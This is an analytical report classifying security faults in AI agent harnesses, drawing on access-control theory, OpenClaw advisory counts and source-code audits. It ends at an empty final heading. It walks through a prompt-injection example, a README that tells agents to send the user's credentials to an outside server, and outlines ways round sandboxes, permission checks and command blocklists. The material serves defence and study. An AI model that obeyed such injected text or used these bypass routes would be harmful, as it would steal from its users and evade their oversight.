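# Security faults in AI agent harnesses: a classification

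## What an agent harness is and where untrusted input enters

An agent harness is the program around a language model that assembles the model's context (the text the model reads before each reply), runs its tool calls, applies permissions and keeps its state. A language model only writes text, so to repair a piece of software, it needs a harness that sends it a request, reads the reply, carries out the action specified in the reply, sends back the result and repeats this until the work is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI are two harnesses for programming work. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven harnesses and defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

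Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, counts as harness everything between a person and the model provider that a multi-step agent needs, which takes in the loop itself, the permission checks, the stored conversation and the window on the screen. The model stays outside, and so do the provider's service that runs it and the internal workings of each tool. The line matters because it settles who can repair a fault. A model that believes a lie in a file may need better training. A harness that runs a command its user had forbidden needs a code change, and a smarter model will not supply one. (An evaluation harness is something else again: it wraps a whole agent in order to run it against test tasks.)

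An agent harness can work without security controls. Barbaste and colleagues found that Mini-SWE-Agent, a research program of roughly 100 lines, works with a single tool that runs shell commands and has no safety controls beyond limits on cost and number of steps. Codex, at the other end of the range of harnesses they studied, has policy rules, a second model that reviews approvals, and operating-system isolation on three platforms.

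### One request through the loop

Suppose a user downloads an open-source repository, starts a harness in its folder and asks it to fix a bug in the date parser. In the repository's README, a stranger has written a paragraph telling AI agents to send the user's login credentials to an outside server. The user hasn't read that paragraph. Placing instructions in content that an agent will read is called indirect prompt injection. The instructions could equally be in a web page or a bug report.

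A repository can contain settings, instructions and programs intended for the harness. Before the model has seen anything, the project trust setting determines whether the harness loads them (trust decision 1). In Claude Code, the user makes this decision in a dialog. According to Anthropic's glossary, until the user accepts, Claude Code holds back some of what the repository supplies, such as rules that would let commands run without asking. The README isn't subject to this check because it is an ordinary file, read only when someone opens it.

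Next the harness assembles the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes Codex's context as a list of items, most of them messages with a role that indicates how much weight the content should have. A system message carries standing instructions from the provider or the harness's makers, a user message normally carries what the person typed, and a tool message carries a tool's output. Developers train models to rank these types. The harness picks the role for each text (trust decision 2), and that role may not match who wrote the text. For example, Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md, a file of project instructions that can sit in the repository, as a user message, just like text the user types. On some models, according to Anthropic's glossary, such additions arrive in a message with the system role.

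An agent should follow a piece of text only if the text has instruction authority, the right to direct the agent, which depends on who wrote it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a more restrictive harness that trusts the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. It trusts no command output and nothing from the repository, so the README has no instruction authority. Neither do the project's own settings files, because any contributor can edit them.

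The model now replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which names a tool and its arguments. Here it asks to read the README. The permission layer, which consists of rules, automatic checks and approval requests, decides whether the call may run (trust decision 3). In Manual mode, Claude Code allows reads inside the project folder without asking for approval. The harness reads the file and appends the text to the context as a tool message, with or without a marker that identifies it as data (trust decision 4). Bolin describes the same sequence with a harmless README. In Codex, each new request repeats the whole previous request and adds new content at the end, so the model would receive the hostile paragraph again at every later step until the harness condenses the conversation.

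The model may well ignore the paragraph. If it complies, it treats text from a source without authority as if the user or operator had issued it, which is instruction-authority confusion. Its next tool call would then open a credentials file and contact the outside server, and the permission layer must again allow or block the call (trust decision 5).

The settings determine how strict that ruling is. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. An approval request shows the user the proposed action and waits for an answer. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex's approval policies range from asking before every command outside a trusted set to never asking, and a reviewer agent can answer in the user's place. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews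 most actions, so the user may never see a given tool call.

The call carries no reliable trace of its origin. A request to open a network connection looks the same whether the user's message or the README prompted it. *Authority Is Not a String* therefore has the harness ignore any authority a call appears to carry and check a record outside the conversation. A harness that runs the call without checking becomes a confused deputy, a privileged program led to use its authority for a party that lacks it.

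The remaining barrier, at execution, is the sandbox, an enforced limit on the files, processes, network and credentials that the agent's commands can reach. The harness chooses how tight to make it (trust decision 6). OpenAI's documentation distinguishes the sandbox mode, which sets what a command can technically do, from the approval policy, which sets when Codex must ask. If the sandbox hides the credentials file, or if its egress allowlist (the list of network destinations that commands may contact) omits the stranger's server, the theft fails even though the call was approved.

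Sandboxes differ in how strongly they isolate code. A container is a group of processes that has a restricted view of the system but shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that has its own kernel and is separated from the host by a hypervisor. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly. In a container escape, code inside a container gains access to the host or to another tenant. "Sandbox escape" is the equivalent term for any kind of sandbox.

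The harness adds the result to the context, and the loop continues until the model replies without a tool call. The harness then shows this last message to the user, usually without checking whether it is true (trust decision 7). Joshi tested ten other harnesses by hand and found none that checks the model's claims at runtime when no tool call supports them, but did not record versions or dates. In the example, the user could see only a message saying that the date parser works again.

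### The six crossings

The README enters by one of several routes. Joshi lists six kinds of input that enter the harness from components it does not control, and treats each as data until the permission layer allows otherwise.

1. Model output. A harness has to interpret a shell command before running it, and its interpretation can differ from the shell's. Joshi's own harness let a short list of harmless command forms run unasked; a review found that its reader could mistake a different command for one of them.

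2. Tool and web content. This is the README's route. A web page can also carry characters that a person looking at the page cannot see. For most web fetches Claude Code runs a separate model call over the page and passes on only the answer, which keeps the raw text away from the main model but still exposes a model to it.

3. Project files. A repository may ship a settings file with rules that allow certain commands. If the harness merges those rules with the user's own, the repository has granted itself permissions. No model needs to be fooled here, because the harness reads the settings directly.

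4. Extensions. A skill is a file of instructions, sometimes with a list of allowed tools, that the model can load for one kind of task. A hook is a handler, often a program, that the harness runs at fixed points, such as before each tool call. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is an open protocol that connects models to outside tools and data, and an MCP server is a program that offers tools through it. Joshi's example is a server whose start command changes after the user approved it, while the approval stays in force.

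5. Other agents' text. A subagent is a second agent started by the first, with its own context and sometimes its own permissions. Suppose the main agent sends one to read the README, and its summary repeats the stranger's demand as a setup step. The demand now arrives in a helper's report. Joshi accepts part of this risk, since a main agent that could not read its helpers' replies would have no use for them.

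6. Turns that start with nobody present. A turn is everything between the message that starts work and the moment the harness hands back control, and a schedule can start one at night. An approval request would then wait forever. A harness that avoids the wait by running in its most permissive mode lets a poisoned page act with full shell and network access. Joshi's rule is to refuse at once anything that would need an answer.

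The list comes from one builder's experience, mostly with a single desktop program, Crewroom. Joshi reports that Crewroom meets 11 of the 30 checklist items, fails 14 and was not tested on the other 5. One of the failed items is the requirement to fence off outside text as data, though Joshi leaves open whether such fences change a model's behaviour under attack.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack surface as any resource, interface or stored state that an adversary can alter to change what the agent or harness does. It groups attack surfaces by resource: repository and workflow files, instructions and skills, tool interfaces, knowledge and memory, external services, and direct user input. Much of this list overlaps with Joshi's six crossings, but only Zhu and colleagues give memory its own category, and only Joshi does so for the unattended turn.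 Joshi also treats the person at the keyboard as the source of authority, whereas Zhu and colleagues allow for a hostile user. Joshi's crossings are a better guide to where a check belongs, while the resource list is more useful for building attacks in a laboratory. Experimenters there report an attack success rate (the share of attack checks that pass) and often utility (the share of legitimate task requirements that the agent still meets).

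### Why a harness holds more privilege than its task needs

Repairing a date parser only requires reading some source files, changing one or two, and running the tests, but the harness can do far more. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, once a user starts the program in a folder, it can use, among other things, any command the user could run from the terminal.

*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) traces this excess access to how harnesses start. A harness runs under its operator's identity and inherits that person's access to files, credentials and the network. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set the opposite rule for computer systems: a program should have only the privileges its job requires, and no access by default.

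Some of the visible limits restrict less than they appear to. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools leave the project folder. According to Anthropic's security documentation, this boundary is only a prompt, so a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. Preventing that requires the separate sandbox. Codex's sandbox, as Bolin described it in January 2026, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits.

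The harness also keeps secrets that the model never sees. *Your Agent Harness Has More Privilege Than Your Agent* (Sarig, 2026) describes a browser harness that fills in login forms itself, and notes that harnesses also hold service keys, session cookies and logs. Sarig writes for Pillar Security, which sells protection for harnesses, so the claim that the harness is the most privileged component of all deserves some caution. But the distinction between the harness's privileges and the model's is sound. An attacker who plants instructions in a README can use only what the harness will do in response to a tool call, whereas one who takes over the harness process also gets its stored passwords and logs.

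Builders leave much of this surplus in place because nobody can list in advance what a bug fix will need. Joshi describes a change that hid credential files from the agent by name as well as by location. It passed a security review, but tests of ordinary work then showed that a session in a subfolder could no longer read the repository's environment file, which holds a project's local configuration. Asking the user for approval more often can also weaken security. Joshi once noticed that a run of harmless approval requests pushed people toward the most permissive mode, which turns off the sandbox in every harness Joshi tested that has such a mode.

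Running the agent on another machine removes much of the access it doesn't need. Anthropic runs each Claude Code cloud session in a separate virtual machine and keeps the user's GitHub credential on its own servers. The virtual machine holds only a short-lived session credential, and a proxy adds the GitHub credential to outgoing traffic. OpenAI runs Codex cloud in containers that cannot reach the user's computer. Working this way is less convenient for the user, because a Claude Code cloud session starts from a fresh copy of the repository and does not read the personal settings on the user's machine.

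## Fault classes derived from access-control theory

Access-control theory covers which person or program may use which file, device or service. Researchers developed it for strangers running programs on the same computer, and by 1988 they had described all the ideas needed to classify harness faults. Each class of fault is the failure of one guarantee.

| Class | Guarantee that fails | Older idea behind it |
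|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and container escape | The agent's commands reach only what the sandbox's settings allow | Confinement |
| Checks that do not cover what runs | The harness checks every action in the form in which it takes effect, and permits no more than the task needs | Complete mediation, fail-safe defaults, least privilege |
| Untrusted text taken as instruction | Only text with instruction authority can direct the use of the user's access | The confused deputy |
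| Trust that outlasts its grounds | An approval ends when its object changes or the user withdraws it | Revocation, time of check and time of use |

### Sandbox and container escape

When a customer runs a stranger's program on private data, the program may pass that data to the program's owner. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, called preventing this the confinement problem. He treated a related problem as largely solved, writing that designers already knew how to run an untrustworthy program without letting it touch files it had no right to. A container escape is a failure at this second problem, and an agent's sandbox has to prevent escapes as well as leaks.

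Lampson's list of leaks includes simple ones, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner can read later. The last is a program that varies how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can read a message in the changing speed. The list also includes the bill for the service, which the owner must see and which can carry a few bits of the customer's data. The bill is a legitimate channel, and harnesses have many such channels. For example, if an egress allowlist includes a code-hosting site, a command may be able to post a password there even when the whole sandbox is working correctly.

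Under Lampson's rules, any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined. The Codex sandbox Bolin described does not cover tools from MCP servers, so the user has to trust each of those servers or confine it separately. Nobody can confine the supervisor, the core of the operating system, so the customer has to trust it. Lampson warned that a trustworthy supervisor is hard to write.

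Every container on a machine depends on the host's kernel for isolation. Code can escape a container through a flaw in that kernel or a setting that exposes one of the host's control interfaces inside the container. Designs that restore this isolation reduce what the user must trust. For example, an attacker who compromises a virtual machine's kernel must still get past the hypervisor to reach the host.

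### Checks that do not cover what runs

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles. Complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object, including during start-up and recovery, and to reliably identify the source of each request. Under fail-safe defaults, the system denies access unless it has been granted. Least privilege limits the damage when a check fails.

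A permission layer often checks the text of a tool call, whereas the operating system acts on what that text resolves to. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* lists several ways the two can differ. A path inside the project folder can be a link to a file outside it. A program on the approved list can have an option that starts a different program.

Mistakes in a list of forbidden commands can also go unnoticed. Saltzer and Schroeder explained that a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let something through, which ordinary work may never reveal, whereas a mistake in a list of permissions tends to block something legitimate, so somebody soon notices.

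The repair is to put the check where the operating system opens the file, starts the process or makes the connection, and to allow only what a rule permits. A sandbox does this, so whether a fault is an escape or an inadequate check depends on the sandbox's settings. If a command reaches a server that the egress allowlist excludes, it has escaped. If the allowlist included the server, the sandbox worked but the permission was too broad, so the fault is an inadequate check. The password posted to a permitted code-hosting site is a fault of this kind.

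### Untrusted text taken as instruction

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the staff gave it permission to write to files in that directory. A customer who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output.

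The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler held the licence, so the operating system let it write to the file, and the billing records were lost.

The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the staff added the licence. Hardy considered the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a way for a program to state whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. That would have stopped this attack, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities.

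Hardy's answer was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use the object it names. A file name only identifies a file, so the system has to work out separately whether the program may write to it. A capability both identifies the file and proves the right to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the customer would hand over another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to the billing file would have no capability for that file and so could not give one to the compiler.

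Hardware can make such tickets unforgeable. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a machine in which every word of memory has an extra bit that marks capabilities. Ordinary write instructions switch the bit off, so a program cannot use them to make up a ticket. It can copy an existing one through a special instruction.

A harness holds the user's authority and reads text from people who have none. When a README leads the harness to open a credentials file, the operating system can check only the user's identity, just as Tymshare's operating system could check only the compiler's licence. The comparison is limited because Hardy's attacker supplied a file name and the compiler's code determined what happened to the file, whereas whoever wrote the README can propose the whole action.

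Capabilities help most when the harness grants them separately for each task. An agent fixing a date parser would receive access to the source folder and the tests, but not to the credentials file. But if a task needs both a secret and the network, the agent holds both capabilities, and hostile text can still influence how it combines them. The harness then also needs a rule about where the secret may go.

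### Trust that outlasts its grounds

Capabilities are also hard to take back. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of Doe, who grants Smith a capability for some stored data and then realises that the data is confidential. Smith may have put copies of the capability anywhere, and Doe cannot cancel them without destroying the data for everyone. One solution is to have the capability point to an intermediate record, which Doe can delete. Another is for the system to check an access control list, which names the people who may use an object, at each use. Even then, a system that caches earlier results can keep granting access after the list has changed.

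Some faults occur because an object changes while the permission stays the same. In a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, a program checks some property of an object and then acts as though the property still held. Two research projects described such flaws in the 1970s, and Bishop and Dilger (1996) later studied them in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*.

In the standard example of a time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaw, a privileged Unix program checks whether its user may write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to the system's password file. The name hasn't changed, so the program uses its high privileges to open the password file. An attacker needs a gap between check and use, and the ability to change what the name refers to during it. Programs can avoid the flaw by performing both steps through a file descriptor,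 a handle that the operating system attaches directly to the file.

In a harness the gap can last for months. Joshi's MCP server has the same fault. Its start command changed after the user approved it, but the approval still applied because the harness had attached it to the server's name, which stayed the same. A better design attaches the approval to a digital fingerprint of the exact content and requires new approval when the content changes. It also gives approvals an expiry date and lets the user withdraw them.

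This class, in which the harness keeps trusting something after the reason for trusting it no longer holds, can look like the class in which a check does not cover what runs. A fault belongs to this class if the harness examined the right thing and that thing later changed, and to the other if the harness never examined the thing that would run.

### One attack through several classes

The README attack can involve all four classes, depending on which boundaries fail.

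1. The user accepts the project trust dialog. Nothing has failed yet, but a contributor might later add a hostile settings file. If the harness loads that file because of the user's old answer, trust has outlasted its grounds.

2. The model reads the README and asks to open the credentials file. This is untrusted text taken as instruction, even if a later barrier blocks the request.

3. The permission layer lets the request through. Perhaps the user's rules stop the file-reading tool from opening credentials but overlook a shell command that does the same thing. That is a check that does not cover what runs.

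4. The agent tries to contact the stranger's server. The user allowed network commands last week, for that day's job only, and the harness still applies the approval. Trust has again outlasted its grounds.

5. The sandbox should now block the connection. If the command gets out through a flaw in the sandbox, it has escaped. If the user had turned the sandbox off, or the allowlist included the server, nothing escaped and the permission was too broad.

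Stopping the attack at any step from the second to the fifth would have prevented this theft. A repair at one step therefore doesn't show that the others are sound, and an incident report should name every boundary that failed. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) matches eleven attacks on agents to the security principles they violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, the principle that data should move only where policy permits, and at least ten also violated another principle.

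### How well the theory fits a language model

Conventional computers can enforce a separation between instructions and data. For example, the processor can prevent any region of memory from being writable and executable at the same time, so text that an attacker sends cannot simply run as a program. A language model has no equivalent mechanism. It reads the system prompt, the user's request and the contents of a README file as one stream of tokens, or fragments of text. The labels that identify the source of each passage are tokens in the same stream. Training makes the model likely to respect these labels but does not guarantee that it will.

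Christodorescu and colleagues explain why an access check that usually works isn't enough. If it refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, attackers can search automatically for the 1% of cases where it fails.

Even perfect labels would leave some cases unresolved. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a bug report, and the report refers to a second one it depends on. A good agent may well read the second report, although the suggestion came from outside text. Tool manuals also come from outside, and the agent has to follow them. Data can mislead an agent without containing an instruction, as when the model copies a bad example from a tool's description. Christodorescu and colleagues expect that separating instructions from data would stop many prompt injections but probably not all.

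The harness also cannot simply track labels through the model. Any input might have influenced the output, so the output has to inherit every input's label, and soon everything carries every label.

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because its job depends on what the user asks next. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance because the app does a fixed set of things. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on one numbered issue on GitLab, a code-hosting site. The right permissions cover only that issue and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the harness needs new permissions. It can clear the context before drawing them up, which is safe but loses useful work, or it can keep the context, which is risky because it already contains a stranger's text.

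*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* argues that many of the most severe harness faults are classical software faults, which agents only speed up by chaining ordinary tools together. Its examples include misleading file paths, exposed credentials and hostile programs hidden in build scripts. These problems don't depend on a language model, and conventional code can check for them without using one. To support "many", the paper lists types of fault but doesn't count faults, and it also proposes a harness designed around this diagnosis.

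In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands where a program expects data, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data separately. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, argues that defences for language models try to impose this separation on a technology that inherently lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the NCSC's warning that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. The NCSC suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy".

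Both arguments are sound, because they mostly concern different classes. Conventional code can enforce the repairs for escapes, inadequate checks and outdated trust, whatever the model does. Instruction-authority confusion has an old name, but Hardy's repair relied on a compiler whose code fixed the purpose of each file it wrote, and a model has no such code. Until models can be made reliable in this respect, the harness has to limit what a confused model can do, and those limits depend on the other three guarantees.

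Theory cannot show how often each class occurs. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings about where there may be trouble, and knew of no complete method for keeping flaws out of large systems. Christodorescu and colleagues chose their eleven attacks to illustrate a variety of vulnerabilities, so we can't use them to estimate how common each class is either. A class that is easy to derive could be rare in real harnesses. Measuring its frequency requires counts from published advisories and source-code audits.

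## Published taxonomies, advisories and source-code audits

A security advisory is a public notice in which a software project describes a flaw, rates its severity and lists the affected versions. Counting advisories can show how common each of the four classes is, but only after someone sorts them into those classes. The published classifications sort by different properties, such as the component that failed or the threat involved, so their counts do not translate directly into the four classes.

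### What the classifications sort on

OpenClaw is an open-source harness that lets people direct an agent on their own computer through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's security advisories by which of ten architectural layers each flaw occurs in. The paper also refers to seven attack techniques, but its abstract names only five, and it does not count advisories by technique. Its second classification instead uses six stages of an attack, from first access to final damage. Five of the stages come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The paper adds the sixth, context manipulation, in which hostile text changes what the model tries to do.

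*From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* divides the misuse of a system's ordinary tools into six domains. It labels each domain with ATT&CK techniques and categories from STRIDE, a list of threat types: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The aim is a checklist that conventional code can enforce without calling a language model.

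*HarnessRisk* (2026), a set of safety tests, groups risks by six phases of a harness's life, including configuration, adding extensions, routine operation, storing state and controlling high-impact actions such as payments. Zhu and colleagues group them by the resource an adversary can alter.

*The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, a community project, scores products on seven layers of defence: compute isolation, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control of actions, and logging. It also includes seven categories of threat and three evaluation dimensions (strength, granularity and portability). TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, explains the strength scale. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces it, and 4 if the protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox. A product counts as protected against data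 theft only if its file, network and credential layers each score at least 2.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, has a list of the top ten risks for agentic AI. TechRadar describes it as a high-level catalogue of threats and mitigations, useful as a checklist. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 papers and identifies nine types of failure.

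The last column of the table matches each scheme to the four classes, shortened to escape, inadequate check, text as instruction, and outdated trust.

| Classification | Sorts on | Useful for | Leaves out | Match with the four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suwansathit and colleagues: ten layers, six attack stages | Component that failed; stage of the attack | Finding the code to repair | Why the boundary failed | Container layer: escape. Command rules: inadequate check. Context window: text as instruction. Outdated trust has no layer |
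| *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*: six domains | Misuse of ordinary tools | Writing rules for conventional code | Whether a model obeys a hostile sentence | Mostly inadequate check; hostile text appears as a way in |
| *HarnessRisk*: six phases | When the fault arises | Following harm from one phase to a later one | Which component failed | Stored state: outdated trust. Routine operation: text as instruction. Action control: inadequate check. Configuration can contribute to an escape |
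| Zhu and colleagues: six attack surfaces | Resource an adversary can alter | Building attacks for a test | Flaws in the sandbox's own code | Most surfaces can carry text as instruction; memory also fits outdated trust |
| *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*: seven layers, seven threats, three dimensions | Barrier and its strength | Comparing products | Whether the model resists hostile text; what happens after a barrier fails | Isolation, file and network layers: escape. Credential and action layers: inadequate check |
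| OWASP agentic list: ten entries | Broad threats | A first checklist | A score that allows comparison | One threat can involve several classes |
| Chen and colleagues: nine failure types | What went wrong | Naming a failure | How often it happens in products | All four, with overlaps |

Chen and colleagues' taxonomy is the closest to the four classes because it also classifies by what went wrong. Its types include instruction confusion, the confused deputy and sandbox escape. It puts weak revocation, which belongs under outdated trust, in a broader type called governance failure. Only three of the 50 papers reviewed were audits, compared with 11 on attacks and 12 on defences. The review found little work on withdrawing permissions or protecting stored memory, so outdated trust may look rare partly because few people have studied it.

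*ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) sorts OpenClaw's faults into six categories. Three of them (bypassed approvals, escapes specific to an operating system, and prompt injection) correspond closely to three of the four classes. The other three (abuse of authentication, supply-chain attacks, and misconfigured infrastructure) could each involve several classes.

Barrier scores are useful when a fault's class depends on the settings. *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* warns about the most common sandbox arrangement, a strong virtual machine with an open network and raw credentials inside. An agent there can send out a password without escaping the virtual machine. The scores need checking because, according to TechRadar, nearly all of those for the 26 products are based on documentation rather than hands-on tests.

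### The OpenClaw advisories

Suwansathit and colleagues collected 470 advisories filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026. A coordinated audit produced the first 73. Another 150 followed in the last twelve days of February, while the project was still merging the first fixes, and 247 more arrived by mid-April.

| Layer | What it does | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Authenticates connections and passes messages between components | 121 | 25.7% |
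| Channel input | Admits messages from chat apps | 119 | 25.3% |
| Command rules | Decide whether a shell command may run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool dispatch | Carries out file, browser and other tool calls | 69 | 14.7% |
| Container boundary | Confines commands in a container | 39 | 8.3% |
| Plugins and skills | Install and load extensions | 28 | 6.0% |
| Context window | Holds the text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
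| Host operating system | Provides the user's shell, files and network | 3 | 0.6% |
| Model provider interface | Exchanges requests and replies with the model | 2 | 0.4% |
| Agent-to-agent messages | Connect agents in one deployment | 1 | 0.2% |

Faults in the same layer can belong to different classes, as the channel layer shows. An operator lists the people whose messages the agent may obey. In 13 of the 35 channel advisories in an earlier February sample, OpenClaw compared that list with names that users can change. On Nextcloud Talk, anyone could get through by adopting an approved person's display name. That is an inadequate check, because a display name doesn't prove who is writing. On Telegram, an approved person could give up a username and somebody else could claim it, which is closer to outdated trust. Both faults let a stranger give the agent instructions, and the repair for both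 was to match only the permanent account identifier. OpenClaw's developers had written a test confirming that approved Telegram usernames got through, and the repair reversed the test's expected result.

Between 22 and 24 February, the OpenClaw project patched three flaws in its command rules that came from judging a command by its text. In one, OpenClaw and the shell joined two lines differently. In another, the user's lasting approval covered a program that can act as many different programs. In the third, a forbidden option also worked under a shortened name. In each case the harness checked something other than what would run. Suwansathit and colleagues suggest that OpenClaw could start approved programs directly, so that no shell reinterprets the text after the check.

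In the container layer, two advisories are rated critical and 14 high. OpenClaw passed its sandbox settings to Docker, the program that runs the containers, without validating them. Anyone who could influence those settings could expose Docker's control interface inside the container and use it to take over the host. The fix added 691 lines and removed six, because OpenClaw had relied on Docker's defaults and had almost no checks of its own to correct.

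Four of the prompt-injection advisories describe outside data, such as Slack channel information or log headers, that OpenClaw placed in the model's context without guarding against hostile content. In another, OpenClaw stored a message from one agent session to another with the user role, which made it indistinguishable to the receiving model from something a person had typed. The developers kept the user role because model providers restrict which roles a conversation may contain, but they added a separate record of the message's origin.

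Severity ratings for single flaws can understate the danger of combining them. In one chain of three flaws, each rated moderate or high, a tool call could set which gateway OpenClaw connected to, and OpenClaw sent its access token to that address. An attacker who received the token could rewrite the rules for approving commands and then run commands on the host. No single check covered the whole path from the model's tool call to the host's shell.

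If every advisory in the gateway, channel, command and tool layers were classed as an inadequate check, that class would contain 386 of the 470 advisories, or 82%. This conversion is crude, and sorting fault by fault would lower the figure. For example, 12 of the 35 channel advisories in the February sample concern leaked credentials or injected content, and the Telegram fault fits outdated trust better. Inadequate checks would probably still be the largest class in this corpus.

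### An automated audit of the same project

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used OpenClaw's advisories to test whether software can find such flaws in source code. Of the 602 advisories published from 31 January to 15 May 2026, they dropped 130 whose repair they could not find and 26 whose affected files contained no JavaScript or TypeScript, which left 446. (The paper's appendix gives 365 as the number with a recorded repair, which is hard to reconcile with 446.) For each of the 446, they recovered the files changed by the repair as they were just before it.

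They derived five fault categories from STRIDE.

- Prompt handling covers untrusted text that enters a prompt or memory, and matches text as instruction.
- Tool and skill execution covers dangerous input to commands, file operations and extension loading, mostly inadequate checks.
- Permission and isolation covers missing limits on what an action can reach, and includes both escapes and inadequate checks.
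- Network and communication covers requests to addresses an attacker chose and secrets that leak into logs, again mostly inadequate checks.
- Authentication and authorisation covers callers who gain access without the right to it, also inadequate checks.

The 446 advisories also carry labels from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard list of software flaws. The most frequent label is authorisation bypass, with 77 cases. There are 31 cases of path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the permitted folder, and 30 of command injection. Another 16 involve an incomplete list of forbidden items, and 15 involve links that lead to an unintended file. Only ten are labelled as time-of-check-to-time-of-use flaws. These labels support the rough picture from the layers, but they are not independent evidence, because both corpora come from the same repository and largely the same months.

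Semgrep and CodeQL are established tools that scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Zhang and colleagues wrote 47 extra rules for Semgrep and 30 extra queries for CodeQL, using only the 229 advisories published before 1 April. They then ran both tools once on the 217 later ones.

| Tool | Later advisories detected with general rules | Detected with the extra rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
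| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

The benchmark counted an advisory as detected if a tool raised any alarm in any file that the repair had changed, even an alarm about unrelated code. On the complete OpenClaw repository, the two tools with the extra rules raised 3,473 and 3,756 alarms. A single reviewer inspected 25 from each and judged six of the 50 (12%) to be genuine examples of the pattern the rule described. With so many false alarms, some of the apparent detections could be due to chance. Running the tools on files that developers had changed for ordinary reasons would show how many, but the benchmark did not include this comparison. The results are stronger evidence that the extra rules direct an auditor to the right file than that they find the flaw.

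The extra rules worked well where unsafe code follows a recognisable pattern. Both tools flagged 13 of the 15 link-following advisories. For incomplete lists of forbidden items, Semgrep flagged 37.5% of the advisories and CodeQL 50%. A list with a missing entry looks like any other list, so a scanner would need information about what the developers meant to forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder's preference for lists of permissions also applies to auditing.

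### Evidence from other harnesses

Incomplete lists of forbidden commands also appear to be common outside OpenClaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a tool that uses a language model to generate ways around such a list and then tests them in a sandbox. Its developers tried it on 1,709 lists from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Some users may also have had a sandbox, so a weak list did not necessarily leave them exposed.

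The source study by Barbaste and colleagues covers July 2026 versions of eleven harnesses. Their safety designs vary widely, and coding ability does not explain the differences. Mini-SWE-Agent has almost no safety controls, yet its developers report results on a standard programming benchmark similar to those of systems about a thousand times its size, so a good benchmark score is not evidence of isolation.

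None of the eleven harnesses uses a general-purpose library for building agents. Each has its own loop, so a fix to one harness's permission code may never reach another with the same mistake. Barbaste and colleagues also compared eight of the harnesses with their versions from April. Over that quarter, developers moved rules about the agent's behaviour out of prompts and into configuration. This could help security, because a model may not follow a rule in its prompt, whereas the harness can enforce a configured rule. The study compares how the harnesses are built and does not test whether their sandboxes or permission checks withstand an attack.

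Joshi tested only one harness, Crewroom, and was also its builder. Crewroom failed 14 of the 30 checklist items. Most of the 30 concern reliability, such as retries and stopping. The nine that concern permissions divide as follows.

| Result | Permission items |
|---|---|
| Held | Detecting whether a person is present; giving extensions no permissions before the user trusts them; keeping stored approvals out of the model's reach |
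| Did not hold | Applying refusals before other rules; approving a shell command only when the harness can read it exactly; hiding credentials from every tool; marking outside text as data |
| Untested | Blocking renames and changes to parent folders in the sandbox; showing the harness's own reason first in an approval request |

Three of the four failed permission items are inadequate checks, and the fourth concerns text as instruction. The items on extensions and stored approvals, which relate to outdated trust, passed. Nobody else rated the results. An item failed if any tested part of it failed. In eight of the 14 failed items, the central rule had already passed a test in Crewroom's own suite, and the failure was in another part of the item.

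### What the counts leave out

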